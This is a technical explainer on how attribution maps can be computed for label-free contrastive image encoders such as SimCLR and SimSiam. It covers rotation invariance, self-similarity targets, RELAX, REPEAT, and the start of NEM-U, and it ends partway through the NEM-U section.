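# Explaining contrastive image encoders such as SimCLR and SimSiam without class labels

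## Contrastive encoders and why they have no class score to explain

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers also called an embedding. Search tools and classifiers can then compare pictures by their embeddings instead of their pixels. The older way to get a good encoder was to train a classifier on many labelled photographs and remove its last layer. SimCLR and SimSiam, both introduced in 2020, need no labels. They train the network to give nearly the same embedding to two altered copies of one photograph.

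Such methods remain useful where labels are hard to obtain. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained SimCLR on photographs of 4,271 plant species, which take expert knowledge to label. But the lack of labels makes it harder to tell which parts of a photograph the encoder used. The standard tools show this with an attribution map, which assigns an importance value to every pixel or region. They usually compute the map from a class score, the number that a classifier gives to one label, such as "dog". An encoder trained without labels outputs a vector instead of a class score.

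### How SimCLR trains an encoder

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, which loops over batches of N images. It makes two "views" of each image. For each view, it crops a random part of the image and resizes it, distorts the colours at random and applies a random blur. This gives 2N views per batch. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views serve as negatives for that pair.

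Each view x̃ passes through the encoder f, by default a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network), which gives an embedding h = f(x̃) of 2,048 numbers. A projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, then maps h to a shorter vector z of 128 numbers:

$$z = g(h) = W^{(2)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(1)}h\big)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number by zero. SimCLR compares the z vectors by cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths play no part. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

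$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over all the other views in the batch. An ordinary classifier would have the same loss if its classes were those 2N − 1 views and the correct class were the partner. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how heavily the most similar negatives weigh.

For example, if τ is 0.5, the partner has a cosine of 0.9 with view i, and there are only two negatives, each with a cosine of 0.1, the loss is about 0.34. If one negative's cosine rises to 0.8, the loss doubles to about 0.70, and training will push that negative away. In practice, each positive pair has 8,190 negatives at the default batch size of 4,096 images.

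This loss does not refer to objects. The way the program alters the images entirely determines what counts as "the same", and a careless choice gives the encoder a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart, which is why they distort the colours as well as cropping. In the recent plant study, Moummad and colleagues identified species by looking up the nearest embeddings, with 3.70% accuracy when they trained with only crops and flips. Accuracy rose to 10.35% when they added colour changes, a reduction in the number of colour levels and geometric distortions, but fell to 8.76% when they also added blur. They argue that blur removes the fine texture and leaf veins that distinguish species. An encoder may therefore carry little information about veins simply because it was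 trained with blur, and a good explanation of that encoder should show this.

After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps h, even though the loss acts on z. Chen and colleagues compared the two layers using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels on the vectors of a frozen network, and h beat z by more than 10 percentage points. They conjectured that training makes z insensitive to the alterations, so the head discards information that may be useful for a later task. To check, they trained more small networks to recover from h or z which alteration an image had undergone. These networks identified which of four rotations had been applied 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, compared with 25% for guessing. Explanations of h and z can therefore differ considerably, even though both concern the same SimCLR model.

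### SimSiam and the missing negatives

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) presents SimSiam, which keeps the two views but drops the negatives. A network trained only to make two views agree can reach a perfect loss by outputting the same vector for every image, an outcome known as collapse. SimCLR prevents collapse with its negatives, while SimSiam avoids it by treating the two views unequally.

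Both views go through the same encoder and projection head, which gives z₁ and z₂. A further small network, the predictor q, then transforms one of them, p₁ = q(z₁), and the loss rewards agreement between p₁ and z₂. The same happens with the roles exchanged. Writing D(p, z) for the negative cosine similarity, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 D\big(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac12 D\big(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\big)$$

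The stop-gradient makes the training program treat the vector inside it as a constant. The update from the first term is therefore computed only to move p₁ towards z₂, not to move z₂ towards p₁.

SimSiam needs both devices. With them, a linear probe on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reached 67.7%. Without the stop-gradient, the loss dropped at once to its minimum of −1 and the probe scored 0.1%, which is chance. The probe also scored 0.1% without the predictor, because the two halves of the loss then add up to a gradient in the same direction as if there were no stop-gradient. It is less clear why the combination prevents collapse. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between two optimisation problems, much as k-means clustering does, but they acknowledge that this does not explain the absence of collapse. In their own comparison, SimSiam did slightly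 better than SimCLR, with 71.3% against 70.4% after 800 passes through the data, and it used batches of 256 images where SimCLR used 4,096.

Whether SimSiam is "contrastive" depends on the definition. Chen and He say the core idea of contrastive learning is to attract positive pairs and repel negative pairs, and they describe SimSiam as SimCLR without the negatives. By that definition SimSiam is not contrastive, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) label it non-contrastive in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*. Others use the word more loosely. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025), for example, presents SimSiam as another example of contrastive learning. The label matters little for explanation, because SimCLR and SimSiam both train vectors through their cosine similarities and neither attaches a name to any output. The word "encoder"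 is also ambiguous, and this causes more confusion. Chen and He count the projection head as part of the encoder, although their linear probe takes its input from before the head, as SimCLR's does. In what follows, "encoder" means the part before the head.

### What the standard attribution methods need

An ordinary classifier outputs one score per class, so it is easy to choose a score to explain. The user picks a class, usually the highest-scoring one, and asks which pixels produced its score. Lin and colleagues call this score the explanation target, written here as s(x) for an image x. The common methods differ in how they divide s(x) among the pixels.

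The simplest takes the gradient, ∂s/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel i changes slightly. A gradient is a local quantity, though, and can be close to zero for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline image x̄, such as a black or blurred picture, and adding up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the image:

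$$a_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt$$

The values aᵢ sum to s(x) − s(x̄), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It credits each pixel with the change in s caused by adding that pixel, averaged over every possible order of adding the pixels. An image has far too many combinations to compute, so practical versions approximate this average. KernelSHAP samples subsets of pixels or regions, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between baseline and image. SHAP's values are also complete, with the average score over a set of baselines in place of s(x̄).

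RISE needs no gradients. It covers the image with thousands of coarse random masks, runs the network on each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by s(masked copy). Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear bright in the result. Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer whose channels still form a rough grid over the image. It weights each channel by the average gradient of s with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of s at the output and works backward layer by layer. It divides each unit's share of s among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels.

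Each of these methods requires s to be a single number. If s is replaced by an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the gradient becomes 2,048 separate maps, RISE has 2,048 competing weights for each mask, and LRP has no single quantity to propagate backward. With a classifier, the label determines which output to explain, but Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, observe that there is no principled way to choose a component of an embedding.

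SimCLR's training loss for a view is also a single number that could be explained, but it depends on the other images in the batch. The same photograph with the same embedding would get a different loss, and so a different map, in a different batch.

### Why no coordinate of the embedding will do

The last layer of a classifier such as ResNet-50 takes an embedding h and computes a score s = wᵀh + b for each class. Training with labels sets the weights w, which tie each class to a direction in embedding space. SimCLR produces h but has no w, so it has no class score. The closest substitute is a single coordinate of h, but that coordinate need not stand for anything.

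For SimCLR's projected vectors Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, turn this into a short proof. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity, and rotate every projected vector by it. Then

$$(Rz_i)^\top(Rz_k) = z_i^\top R^\top R\, z_k = z_i^\top z_k$$

The rotation also preserves lengths, so every cosine stays the same, and so does the loss. The network needs no new layer to perform the rotation, because the head ends in the matrix W⁽²⁾, which can be replaced by R W⁽²⁾, a matrix of the same size. The small penalty that SimCLR's training puts on large weights is unchanged too, since a rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. But the seventeenth coordinate of the rotated network's output is a mixture of all 128 original coordinates, so its attribution map would look different even though the training objective has the same value.

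For SimSiam, the predictor q must also change, because the loss compares q(z₁) with z₂ and q would not fit rotated inputs. Replacing q with q′(u) = R q(Rᵀu), which undoes the rotation, predicts, and rotates again, gives q′(Rz₁) = R q(z₁). Its cosine with Rz₂ equals the original cosine between q(z₁) and z₂. The predictor begins and ends with plain matrices, so it can absorb both rotations. Crabbé and van der Schaar make a similar point about autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Rotating the compressed code does no harm, they note, as long as the decoder undoes the rotation.

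Batch normalisation complicates the SimSiam case slightly. The projection head ends with this step, which rescales each coordinate separately to a standard spread across the batch. The default version then applies a learnable scale and offset, which together with the earlier weights can produce any rotation of the output. Chen and He also trained a version without the scale and offset, which was almost as accurate. That version could produce only rotations that leave every coordinate with the standard spread.

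A more serious limit of the argument is that it concerns z, which most users discard. They keep the embedding h, which is an average of ReLU outputs and so has no negative coordinates. Wang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and no ReLU can produce the second. The projection head could compensate for a rotated h, since W⁽¹⁾Rᵀ is again an ordinary matrix, but the encoder generally could not produce the rotated h.

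Experiments on other networks also indicate that ReLU ties a layer to its axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for coordinates that a function like ReLU singles out, and shows that when a small model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, any rotation of that layer gives an identical model. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), randomly rotating the layers of a trained image classifier lowered its accuracy, and retraining could not undo the damage. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) counts matches between single units and concepts that people had defined in advance. Rotation had lowered that count in AlexNet, an early image classifier, but did not lower it in two later networks with no activation function at the layer tested.

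It is less clear whether separately trained networks learn the same coordinates. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that networks trained from different random starts match better along their own axes than along rotated ones. The 2023 paper on privileged bases argues against such convergence because it found so much variation between trained networks. None of these experiments used SimCLR or SimSiam, so they are evidence about ReLU layers in general.

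The coordinates of h are therefore not interchangeable, but that does not give them a known meaning. For contrastive features, the direct evidence is discouraging but imperfect. Wang and colleagues looked up the images that most strongly activated each SimCLR feature and found planes and deer under the same coordinate. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) took the images that activate each coordinate and computed the share that belongs to the most frequent class. Standard contrastive features scored exactly at chance, with 10% on a ten-class dataset and 1% on two datasets with a hundred classes each. They would score this whatever the coordinates encode, because standard features are non-zero on practically every image, so the images that activate a coordinate are effectively the entire dataset.

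Changing the training can also make the coordinates more meaningful. Wang and colleagues put a ReLU just before the loss, which removes the freedom to rotate the coordinates. About 90% of the values for each image became zero, and the images under one coordinate resembled each other much more. With a further refinement, Cui and colleagues raised the class share on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet from 15% to 36%. But this method produces a new encoder, so it doesn't explain an existing SimCLR model.

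A meaningful coordinate would not guarantee a readable map either. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on variational autoencoders trained so that each coordinate should follow one factor of variation, such as the position or size of a shape. They trained 120 models on each of two datasets and drew attribution maps for single coordinates. Even in the models with the most distinct maps, a coordinate could respond to the interior of one square and only to the edges of a very similar one. On the dataset of simple shapes, stronger separation of the factors was associated with more overlap between the maps, probably because position and size are both visible at a shape's edges, so coordinates that encode different factors depend on the same pixels.

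### Three questions in place of one

An encoder trained without labels has no direction like the classifier's w, so an explanation has to get one from somewhere else. Most proposals compute the score to be explained from cosines or dot products between embeddings, because these don't change when all the embeddings are rotated together. The proposals differ in what they compare the image with, and that choice changes what is being explained.

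One can ask which pixels would move the embedding most if they changed. The image's own embedding then supplies the direction, and the number to explain is the similarity between the embeddings of the image and an altered copy. The reeds may matter as much as the bird, and no outside standard rules them out, because the question concerns everything the vector records. The answer also depends on the layer. Given the rotation experiment above, the heron's upright posture probably counts for more in h than in z.

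A user can also ask what makes an image similar to other images. The direction in embedding space then comes from those other images, which can be a reference set or a single second image. If the photograph is compared with herons in flight against an empty sky, the similarity comes from the bird, and the reeds contribute nothing or reduce it. If it is compared with pictures of marshland, the reeds could account for most of the similarity. The photograph's embedding is the same in both cases, so a map reported without the comparison is incomplete.

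Another option is to explain what a later task would use from the embedding. This requires labels to train a linear probe, which learns a weight vector w for each class on top of the frozen encoder. All the standard methods then apply unchanged, but the map depends on the probe as well as the encoder. A probe for bird species may rely on the beak and neck, while one for habitat may rely on the reeds. Both maps can miss information that is prominent in the embedding if neither probe needs it.

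## Scoring an image by its similarity to itself

People often choose an image encoder before they know everything they will use it for. A museum might embed its photographs to search them by similarity, then train a classifier on the same embeddings a year later. An attribution map for one label or one set of reference images would be relevant to only one of these uses. A map for the whole embedding is relevant to all of them, because no later step that works from the embedding alone can recover what the encoder left out. It also requires only the encoder and the image.

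Such maps can also reveal differences between encoders that accuracy does not measure. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) point out in *RELAX* that two encoders with similar accuracy on a later task need not use the same features. Crabbé and van der Schaar found such differences among encoders for handwritten digits. They trained three encoders without labels, one to rebuild an image, one to remove noise and one to fill in a missing part, and took a fourth from a digit classifier. The encoders' maps for the same digits had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps agreed with the other maps about as well as those agreed with each other, so adding labels changed the maps no more than switching to another unlabelled task did.

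The explanation divides the image's self-similarity among its pixels. Self-similarity is the similarity between the image's embedding and that of an altered copy. It can be measured as an inner product or a cosine, which fail in different ways.

### From class probabilities to an inner product

Crabbé and van der Schaar begin with an ordinary classifier, where f_j(x) is the probability of class j. Instead of explaining only the most probable class, they suggest drawing a map for every class and adding the maps together, each weighted by its probability:

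$$b_i(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j,x)$$

Here a_i(f_j, x) is the importance of pixel i for output j. If a classifier gives "heron" 60% and "egret" 40%, the combined map is 0.6 times the heron map plus 0.4 times the egret map. With a thousand classes this would take a thousand maps. But many attribution methods are linear, which means that the map for a weighted sum of outputs equals the same weighted sum of the separate maps. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all have this property. For these methods one map is enough, with the weighted sum itself as the explanation target:

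$$g_x(x')=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x')$$

The weights f_j(x) come from the original image and stay fixed. Only x′, the altered copy, varies. Nothing in this step requires the outputs to be probabilities, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace them with the coordinates of an embedding. The target is then the inner product of two embeddings:

$$g_x(x')=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle$$

The weights still make sense for the embedding h, whose coordinates are never negative. A coordinate at zero contributes nothing, and a larger one counts for more. In the projected vector z, a coordinate can be negative, but its weight is then negative too, so the product of the weight and the altered copy's coordinate is positive as long as that coordinate keeps the same sign. A few lines of code around the encoder compute g, and any linear attribution method can use it. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied g to a SimCLR encoder,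 among others, and found that hiding the highest-scoring pixels moved the embedding more than hiding random ones.

The completeness of Integrated Gradients and SHAP carries over as well. At x′ = x the target equals ⟨f(x), f(x)⟩, the squared length of the embedding, so

$$\sum_i b_i(x)=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-b_0$$

For Integrated Gradients, b₀ is ⟨f(x), f(x̄)⟩, the inner product with the embedding of the baseline image x̄. For SHAP, it is the average inner product over a set of baseline images. (The formula for Integrated Gradients in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix starts its path at x instead of x̄. That would break completeness, but they ran a standard software library, so it looks like a misprint.)

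Since rotations preserve inner products, rotating the embedding changes neither g nor its map.

### A three-pixel example

Take an encoder that turns three pixels into two coordinates, f(x) = (x₁, x₂ + x₃), and the image x = (2, 1, 1). The embedding is (2, 2), and the target is

$$g_x(x')=2x'_1+2(x'_2+x'_3)$$

The gradient is 2 for every pixel. Multiplying it by the pixel values gives 4, 2 and 2, which sum to 8, the squared length of (2, 2). This encoder is linear, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers.

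A simpler idea is to compute the gradient of each coordinate separately and average them. The gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and multiplying by the pixels gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. So far the two approaches agree on the proportions. They part ways when the embedding rotates:

| Explanation target | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, any rotation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
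| Averaged gradients, original axes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged gradients, rotated 45° anticlockwise | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged gradients, rotated 45° clockwise | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Averaging the gradients is equivalent to explaining the mean of the coordinates, and a rotation changes which combination of features that mean contains. Rotating in one direction cancels out pixels 2 and 3, and rotating in the other cancels out pixel 1. The map for SimCLR's z is therefore arbitrary. For h, whose axes are not interchangeable, the mean has a fixed meaning, the average activation, but it gives a barely active coordinate as much weight as the most active one.

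This difference has caused some confusion. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX with averaged gradients and found that RELAX's maps overlapped objects better. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) cited that work to claim that Crabbé and van der Schaar's framework performs worse than the alternatives, but the RELAX experiments had not tested the inner product. Several of the same researchers later tested it on encoders trained with labels. The best inner-product method matched RELAX's overlap score on one of two datasets with a ResNet-50 and scored lower in the other comparisons.

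### The inner product also measures length

The plain gradient of g has a simple interpretation. Differentiating with respect to x′ and then setting x′ = x gives

$$\frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x'_i}\bigg|_{x'=x}=\sum_j f_j(x)\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)=\frac12\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

With one copy of the embedding held fixed, the gradient of its inner product with itself is half the gradient of its squared length. A plain gradient map of the inner product therefore shows how changing each pixel would lengthen or shorten the embedding, but SimCLR and SimSiam compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

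The cosine in SimCLR's loss applies to z. If the projection head has the form given earlier, without constant terms, doubling h doubles z, so the length of h does not affect the cosine. SimSiam's head, however, contains batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from every coordinate, so doubling h can change the direction of z.

The three-pixel encoder shows the problem with using the inner product as the measure. Doubling the brightness of the image gives x′ = (4, 2, 2) and the embedding (4, 4). The inner product rises from 8 to 16, so by this measure the brighter copy is more similar to the original than the original is to itself, even though the embedding's direction has not changed. Changing the original image to x′ = (3, 0, 1) instead gives the embedding (3, 1). The inner product is still 8, although the embedding has turned by about 27 degrees and its cosine with the original has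 dropped to 0.89. A search engine that ranks images by cosine would give the brighter copy the same score as the original and the second altered image a lower one.

Whether an explanation should include the embedding's length depends on how the embedding is used. Length affects a linear probe's class scores, so including it is reasonable there. Cosine similarity ignores length, so including it is a distraction when explaining cosine search. Integrated Gradients helps by using gradients from beyond the immediate neighbourhood of x, but its values still add up to a quantity that contains the squared length.

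### Cosine similarity is flat at the top

Replacing the inner product with the cosine, c_x(x′) = sim(f(x), f(x′)), removes the problem but creates another. The cosine cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when x′ = x. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its maximum, so the plain gradient of c_x at x is zero for every pixel. Grad-CAM fails for the same reason, since it weights each channel by its average gradient. If the software then stretches the map to the full range of colours, the map may show only rounding errors.

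The pixels do affect the cosine, but the effect is noticeable only for larger changes. In the example, brightening pixel 1 from 2 to 2.1 lowers the cosine by about 0.0003, while hiding that pixel lowers it by 0.29.

An explanation of cosine self-similarity therefore has to compare the image with copies that differ from it substantially. Integrated Gradients does so by starting from a baseline, and its values sum to 1 − c_x(x̄). The gradient is zero only at the end of the path, at x. If the path starts from a black image, however, the three-pixel encoder's embedding grows longer without changing direction, so the cosine is 1 at every point after the start and Integrated Gradients gives every pixel zero. Real encoders have constant terms, so they won't behave exactly like this, but fading a whole image to black is still a poor way to find which parts determine the direction of its embedding.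 Hiding some parts and leaving others visible is more informative, because it changes the balance between features.

### How RELAX works

RELAX is essentially RISE with cosine self-similarity in place of the class score. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the program draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 0 or 1, by default with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts a piece of the right size from a random position. The result is a mask M with soft edges and values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens some areas and keeps others. After repeating this N times, RELAX gives pixel i the score

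$$\bar R_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N c_x(x\odot M_n)\,M_{n,i}$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible.

Wickstrøm and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cosine: earlier work suggests that direction carries most of the meaning in a network's vectors, the cosine has no settings to tune, and many encoders use it in their training loss. The last reason is weaker than it looks because RELAX explains h, whereas SimCLR's loss applies the cosine to z. Training on crops also trains the network to produce similar vectors when part of the image is missing. The better this works, the less a masked copy's vector will differ from the original's, and the fainter the map will be.

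In their experiments, Wickstrøm and colleagues updated the map after every mask and divided by the total mask value at the pixel, ΣM_{n,i}, instead of by N. This makes the score a weighted average of the similarities, with more weight on the copies that show the pixel clearly. The masks show every pixel equally often in the long run, so both formulas eventually produce the same ranking.

The three-pixel image has only seven binary masks that leave at least one pixel visible, few enough to try them all. The cosine between the masked copy's embedding and the original's is 0.71 if only one pixel is visible, 0.71 for pixels 2 and 3 together, 0.95 for pixel 1 with either of the others, and 1 for the full image. Each pixel is visible in four of these copies, and the average cosine over those four is 0.90 for pixel 1 and 0.84 for pixels 2 and 3.

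The ranking matches that of the inner product, but the scores do not add up to any particular quantity. Even a useless pixel would get a high score, because its score also reflects whatever else was visible at the same time. Only the differences between pixels' scores are informative, and these can be very small. In an example map from the 2025 conference version of *REPEAT*, a follow-up to RELAX, the scores run from about 0.79 to 0.81, and the colour scale stretches this range from deep blue to deep red.

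Masking also produces images unlike any in the encoder's training data, so part of the drop in similarity may come from the dark patches themselves rather than what they cover. To check this, Wickstrøm and colleagues filled the hidden areas with random noise that matched the dataset's average brightness and variation. The maps overlapped objects about as well as before. The results therefore probably don't depend on the patches being black, although images filled with noise are also unlike the training data.

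### How many masks are enough

Random masks introduce random error, and Wickstrøm and colleagues derived a limit on it. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the error at a given pixel is below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They used 3,000 masks and wrote that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. Their own formula does not support this. With δ = 0.01, ln(2/δ) is about 5.3, and 3,000 masks give

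$$t=\sqrt{\frac{5.3}{2\times 3000}}\approx 0.03$$

Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. The journal version of *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim unchanged. The formula also covers only one pixel at a time. If the guarantee must hold for all 50,176 pixels of an image at once, the simplest method is to add up the probabilities of failure, which raises t to about 0.05.

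The follow-up paper, *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), gives the earlier error as 0.035 with a probability of 0.95 and does not mention the 0.01. It then tries to reduce the number of masks, using the fact that similarities never span the whole range from 0 to 1. On 1,000 photographs, with a ResNet-18, they lay between 0.5 and 0.84. The new formula multiplies the old number of masks by the width of the range, and the paper concludes that 1,258 masks are enough. But a width of 0.34 would give about 512. The narrow range is also invalid here, because RELAX averages the similarity multiplied by the mask value, and that product is zero whenever the mask hides the pixel. With a range from 0 to 0.84, the formula gives about 1,265, so the printed number is nearly right, although the stated reasoning does not produce it.

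The actual error is much smaller than the guaranteed worst case of 0.03, which would make a map useless if its scores span 0.02. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed this in the RELAX paper by measuring the error on ten images, using the average of ten runs of 10,000 masks as the reference.

The choice of formula strongly affects how noisy the map is. Suppose the similarities average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and hardly depend on any single pixel. With 3,000 masks, dividing by N gives a typical error of about 0.005. It also halves the scores, which shrinks the map's range from 0.02 to 0.01, so the error is half the range. Most of this error comes from chance differences in how often the masks show each pixel. Dividing by the total mask value corrects for these differences and reduces the typical error to about 0.001, against a range of 0.02. Anyone who implements RELAX from its main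 equation instead of the published code could therefore get much noisier maps.

Each map still takes a lot of computation, as Møller and colleagues note. It requires thousands of passes through the encoder, whereas a gradient requires one forward and one backward pass.

### What the uncertainty estimate measures

RELAX also produces a second map, which is meant to show how far to trust the first:

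$$\bar U_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\big(c_x(x\odot M_n)-\bar R_i\big)^2M_{n,i}$$

The uncertainty measures how widely the similarities vary among the masked copies in which pixel i is visible. This works only if R̄ᵢ is the average of those similarities, which requires dividing by the total mask value. If every masked copy had a similarity of exactly 0.8 and half the masks showed the pixel, dividing by N would give R̄ᵢ = 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.08, even though the similarities don't vary. Dividing by the total mask value gives the correct results, 0.8 and zero.

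Even then, "uncertainty" is a misleading name. The estimate describes a property of the image and the encoder, not the error from using too few masks, so it does not shrink as more masks are added. Suppose the similarity for a photograph of a bird is 0.9 whenever the bird is visible and 0.5 whenever it is hidden. A pixel on the bird scores 0.9 with no variation. A pixel in the sky scores 0.7 with a variance of 0.04, because the bird is visible in only some of the masks that show that pixel. With enough masks both scores are known precisely, and the sky counts as "uncertain" only because it is unimportant.

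U-RELAX, a version of the method, uses this second map to filter the first. It sets a pixel's score to zero unless the pixel's uncertainty is below γ times the mean or median uncertainty in the image, where γ is a constant. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the median with γ = 1, which always removes about half the pixels, however uncertain the map is overall.

The filter can also discard pixels that the encoder uses. In the three-pixel example, the variance is 0.013 for pixel 1 and 0.018 for each of the others. The median is 0.018, so U-RELAX keeps pixel 1 and deletes pixels 2 and 3, even though the second coordinate of the embedding depends only on those two pixels. Something similar may happen in real photographs. Wickstrøm and colleagues show a picture of two birds in which U-RELAX erases the one in the background. The result is easier to read, but the encoder may still have used that bird.

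REPEAT replaces this estimate with one based on how consistently a pixel counts as important, because a pixel can be clearly important even when its score is imprecise. If any score above 2 counts as important, a pixel at 5.6 ± 1.2 is as safely important as one at 5.6 ± 0.1. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with fresh masks, about 1,000 per run, and marks a pixel as important in a run if its score is at least the average for that run's map. If a pixel were marked as important in a fraction p of the runs, its uncertainty would be p(1 − p), which is zero if all runs give the same result and largest if they split evenly.

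REPEAT modifies that fraction by multiplying each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map, so that important pixels can still be ranked. A pixel that passed all ten times with half the highest score would therefore get p = 0.5, which means the greatest possible uncertainty, even though every run gave the same result. This hardly matters with RELAX, because all the scores are close to the maximum, but it could matter with KernelSHAP, which Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried as the underlying method.

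The two main tests of the uncertainty maps used encoders trained with labels, so none of this evidence comes from SimCLR or SimSiam. One test compared a trained network with a copy with random weights, assuming that the trained network should have the more concentrated map. On a ResNet-50, REPEAT passed with a score of 0.48, while RELAX narrowly failed with −0.08. The other test used uncertainty to tell ordinary photographs from satellite images, which the encoder had not been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000.

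RELAX's score of zero means that its uncertainty separated the two kinds of image perfectly but in the wrong direction, with lower uncertainty for the unfamiliar ones. REPEAT can fail in the same way. It scored 0.001 when Wickstrøm and colleagues used small pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images and a vision transformer as the encoder. They suggest that this happened because the pictures have large black backgrounds, which every run would mark as unimportant. Neither estimate reliably indicates that an image is unlike the training data.

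### Whether similarity to oneself means anything

A more basic objection applies to all of these methods. People normally use similarity to compare two different things. It is hard to say what a user learns from a cosine of 0.8 between a heron photograph and a half-hidden copy of itself, whereas a class score at least refers to something the user can name.

A user can learn from what makes the similarity score fall without interpreting the score itself. If hiding the reeds in a photograph changes the embedding as much as hiding the heron, a biologist who wants to sort photographs by species learns, without a label, that the encoder is as sensitive to the reeds as to the bird. An example from Wickstrøm and colleagues supports this use of the score. They applied RELAX to histograms of oriented gradients, an older technique that uses fixed rules to describe an image by the directions of its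 edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the map emphasised a cord running along the stairs, while the maps for SimCLR and another self-supervised encoder centred on the cat. The emphasis on the cord makes sense because the older technique is known to respond to sharp edges. A single picture is weak evidence, but in this case the correct result was roughly known in advance.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

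Self-similarity can show what an encoder responds to, but not why. The map would highlight both a heron's beak and the reeds without showing what the embedding records from each. It can also understate features that duplicate each other. In the picture of two birds, SimCLR's map gave little weight to the bird in the background, while the map for an encoder trained with labels highlighted both. SimCLR may not have responded to the second bird, or the first may have supplied the same information, so that hiding the second made little difference. Comparing the image only with altered copies of itself cannot distinguish between these explanations.

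## Learned masks and activation maps

RELAX takes about two seconds per image because it runs the encoder on thousands of masked copies. At that rate, a million images would take nearly 24 days on one graphics card. Two methods from 2024 avoid most of this work. NEM-U trains a second network to predict a mask in one step, and LaFAM averages activations that the encoder has already computed.

### How NEM-U learns to predict a mask

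Marking the important part of a picture resembles segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Møller and colleagues therefore built NEM-U from a U-Net, a standard segmentation network. A U-Net compresses an image in stages, then expands it with a decoder that also receives each stage's output. In NEM-U, the encoder under study does the compressing with its weights frozen, and only the decoder is trained. The decoder has 9 to 10 million parameters and outputs a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

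The training loss compares three embeddings: those of the full image x, the part that the mask keeps, and the part that it hides. Write a for the cosine between the full image and the kept part, and b for the cosine between the kept part and the hidden part:

$$a=\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),f(m\odot x)\big),\qquad b=\mathrm{sim}\big(f(m\odot x),f((1-m)\odot x)\big)$$

The loss that Møller and colleagues describe in words is then

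$$\mathcal L=-\lambda_1 a+\lambda_2\lVert m\rVert_1+ab$$

The first term keeps the embedding close to the original. The second keeps the mask small; ‖m‖₁ is treated here as the average mask value. The last term pushes the mask towards pure black and white, since a half-transparent object would appear in both the kept and removed parts and make them similar. Because b is multiplied by a, the last term matters only once the kept part resembles the original.

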